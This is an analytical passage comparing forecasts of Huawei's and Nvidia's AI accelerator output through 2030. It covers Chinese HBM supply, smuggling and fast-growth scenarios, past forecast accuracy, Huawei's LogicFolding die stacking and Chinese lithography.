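The baseline leaves out stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and also the slower memory in the 950PR. It therefore estimates what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. The main inputs are:

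| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers a month, at year end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of them | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |

Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also expanding their chip production. The forecast for 2028 is about 1 million H100 equivalents for Huawei and nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the bottom of its range for Nvidia, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much.

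This baseline assumes that Chinese memory makers improve quickly. One million H100 equivalents in 2028 is roughly a million Ascend 960s with 288 GB each, which together need 12 times as much memory as the 240,000 chips of 2026. If CXMT expands steadily, the number of memory wafers for these chips grows only about sixfold, so each wafer has to provide nearly twice as much usable memory.

The wafer forecasts come from SemiAnalysis, whose 2025 forecast for CXMT's HBM proved much too high. The starting point may also be too high, since Downing reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

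### Memory supply and compute per gigabyte

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and Huawei into how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute each pairs with a gigabyte of it. The table gives Nvidia's figures as multiples of Huawei's, which count only Ascend chips with Chinese HBM.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| **Total compute** | about 200 | about 100 |
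| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | 71 | 32 |

In 2026 Huawei's problem is almost entirely a lack of memory. By 2028 its weaker chips will matter nearly as much, because Nvidia will have moved mostly to Rubin Ultra. More memory alone would then leave a ninefold gap in compute, or a threefold gap in bandwidth.

The 2028 split is sensitive to how much memory Nvidia uses. If Rubin Ultra kept its original 1 TB and doubled Rubin's speed, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would have about five times as much compute per gigabyte as the 960, and the total gap would be about 55.

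The 2026 figure of 200 is much larger than the actual 26-fold gap in output because most Ascends made in 2026 don't contain Chinese HBM. The biggest omission is the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too. Including Epoch AI's estimate of 750,000 of these chips narrows the gap to about 46-fold.

That omission also matters for later years. Epoch AI wrote that Huawei's roadmap through 2029 showed no plans to use slower memory again. The revised roadmap appears to include such a chip, the 960PR, which has a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth. Two million 960PRs in 2028 would triple Huawei's output in the baseline, to about 3 per cent of Nvidia's. They would mostly be useful for prefill.

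### Tenfold smuggling and fast growth

In one of two scenarios far more favourable to Huawei, Epoch AI assumed that the company smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it. Huawei's output would then rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI calls smuggling this much memory implausible and estimates that it would cost over $40 billion, assuming $15 per gigabyte. The price the Shenzhen broker quoted in autumn 2026 is about $167 per gigabyte if a unit is a 24 GB stack. At that price, the same memory would cost around $450 billion, three times what Bernstein expects Chinese companies to spend on AI in 2027.

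The second test assumes that China can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity in 2030 at only 1.4 million wafers a month. Under the test's assumptions, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's.

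For this test Epoch AI had to guess the specifications of the Ascend 980. It guessed the memory correctly, at 384 GB. Its implied FP8 rate of 8 PFLOP/s was slightly above the 7.2 that Huawei later announced, so the result hardly changes. In FP4, however, Huawei now promises 28 PFLOP/s, while Epoch AI assumed 16. By that measure, Huawei's 2030 output would be 21 to 32 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

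Huawei could run short of logic dies before it got that far. The scenario requires 3 to 4.5 million 980s. Each does 7.2 times as much FP8 arithmetic as a 950, but SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Without other improvements, a 980 would need about six times as much logic silicon as a 950, or twelve dies of the size used in the 950. At a 35 per cent yield, producing them would take 59,000 to 88,000 wafers a month, not counting packaging losses. China was reportedly making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in early 2026.

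### McGuire's forecast and the record so far

McGuire reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 by a simpler method, multiplying assumed chip numbers by the performance in each company's roadmap. In the high case, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and their total compute equals 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The median case assumes half as many chips, which gives 1 per cent in 2027. Both cases assume that Huawei makes only Ascend 950s in 2027. The high case would give about 3 per cent if half of that year's chips were Ascend 960s.

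The next table compares some earlier forecasts with what has happened since. The original Huawei dates are from Caixin Global's *Huawei unveils three year AI chip roadmap as Nvidia faces setbacks* (2025).

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025: China makes 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | Huawei alone delivered about 800,000, many with foreign dies and memory |
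| Patel and colleagues, September 2025: fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 without more smuggled HBM | Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, nearly twice as many, half of them with slower memory |
| McGuire, December 2025: no Huawei chip beats the H200 until late 2027 | Huawei now promises one for early 2027 |
| McGuire, December 2025: Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips in 2026 | Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million |
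| Huawei, September 2025: 950PR in early 2026, 950DT in late 2026 | The 950PR was still scarce in September; Huawei expects to deliver 950DT supernodes in volume around the end of the year |

American forecasters have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei could obtain or make. They have predicted its share of compute more accurately, partly because some of their errors cancelled out. McGuire's high case came close to Epoch AI's figure for that share in 2026 because it assumed too many chips for both companies.

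Huawei has kept roughly to its release dates, but those dates are weak evidence of how many chips it can produce. Peddie (2026) points out in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the newly announced figures still need to be confirmed by a datasheet.

### LogicFolding

LogicFolding is Huawei's name for stacking two or more logic dies and splitting one circuit between them. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimetre of the package. Some signals also travel a few micrometres up or down instead of a long way across the die, so the chip can run faster or at a lower voltage.

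Stacking could eventually help with memory too. A die normally exchanges data through its edges. Doubling its width and height quadruples its area, and so its computing capacity, but only doubles the length of its edges. Memory bonded on top of the logic can connect across the die's whole surface. Tom's Hardware has reported on the idea that Chinese accelerators built this way could rival Nvidia's Blackwell.

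Huawei is trying LogicFolding first on its Kirin phone processors. For the 2026 Kirin, it reports 54 per cent higher density, 41 per cent lower power and a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI notes that the last two gains come from different settings, so a phone can't have both at once. Huawei measured the power saving at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts, against 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts for the older chip. Power rises roughly with clock speed and the square of the voltage, so the lower settings alone would cut power by about 39 per cent. According to Huawei, folding lets the new chip match the older one's performance at those lower settings.

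An Ascend is much harder to fold than a phone chip:

- **Yield.** If 70 per cent of Kirin-sized dies work, about half of two-die stacks have two good dies. For dies the size of the Ascend 950's, at a 35 per cent yield, the figure is 12 per cent. For dies near the maximum size it is about 1 per cent. Testing dies before bonding avoids much of this loss, unless the factory bonds whole wafers.
- **Heat.** A phone processor draws about 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds. Stacking puts more of that heat under each square millimetre and makes it harder to remove, and the power supply has to reach every layer.

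Huawei plans to practise stacking logic on several generations of phone chips, which it makes by the tens of millions. Epoch AI lists the Ascend 990, due in 2030, as Huawei's first AI chip to use the technique. Nvidia's Feynman should have stacked logic in 2028, with much denser layers.

As with HBM, export controls leave bonding machines mostly unrestricted but cover equipment for filling the vertical connections. Huawei would need that equipment to stack three or more layers. Its target for 2031 is a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process, or 400 million transistors per square millimetre. This probably requires at least three layers, because two layers of its present transistors can reach only about 310 million. Even if Huawei reaches that target, Epoch AI expects the chip to be less efficient and more expensive than a single-layer chip made on a real 1.4 nm process.

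### Chinese lithography

Epoch AI thinks China's own extreme-ultraviolet machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. Until then, SMIC would have to keep printing its finest layers in several stages, and its transistor density would stay at about half of TSMC's best even as both companies improve.

An earlier breakthrough in lithography would change the forecasts for the early 2030s more than those for 2028, because SMIC would still have to install the machines, develop a process around them and raise its yield. Better lithography for logic chips also wouldn't relieve a shortage of HBM.

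### What the optimists assume

Patel and colleagues give the most optimistic estimate for logic, calculating that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Ascends. This estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's low forecast because the dies are of little use without memory. The two would conflict only if Huawei could get much more HBM than Epoch AI expects, or could do useful work with slower memory.

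Huawei's optimism is mainly about utilisation. Yang Chaobin, a senior Huawei executive, claims that the company's interconnect raises utilisation in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20 to 35 per cent (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). The same chips would then do 1.75 times as much work.

Wang cited a Huawei simulation that found a larger gain, 2.75 times, from replacing eight-chip servers with 4,096-chip supernodes. Wang also said communication takes more than 40 per cent of training time in clusters of ordinary servers. If it took 40 per cent, eliminating it entirely would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a gain of 2.75 times, communication would have to take at least 64 per cent of training time, or the supernodes would have to bring some other improvement.

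Even the larger figure can't make up for a 26-fold difference in output, let alone a hundredfold one, but it could still determine whether a particular Chinese cluster trains a competitive model.

The pessimistic forecasts also depend on Nvidia's growth. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to more than quadruple between 2026 and 2028, which requires customers to keep buying and memory makers to keep expanding. Huawei's 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 would be 52 to 78 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output. On the most favourable supply assumptions, Huawei would be a little over four years behind Nvidia in annual output.

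Chinese demand for AI will probably grow faster than Huawei's output. Wang said that China's AI services process about 500 trillion tokens a day and expects that figure to be on the order of a million trillion by 2030, a 2,000-fold increase. In Epoch AI's fast-growth scenario, Huawei's annual output would grow only about 14- to 20-fold, so most of the increase in tokens would have to come from models that need much less computing per token.
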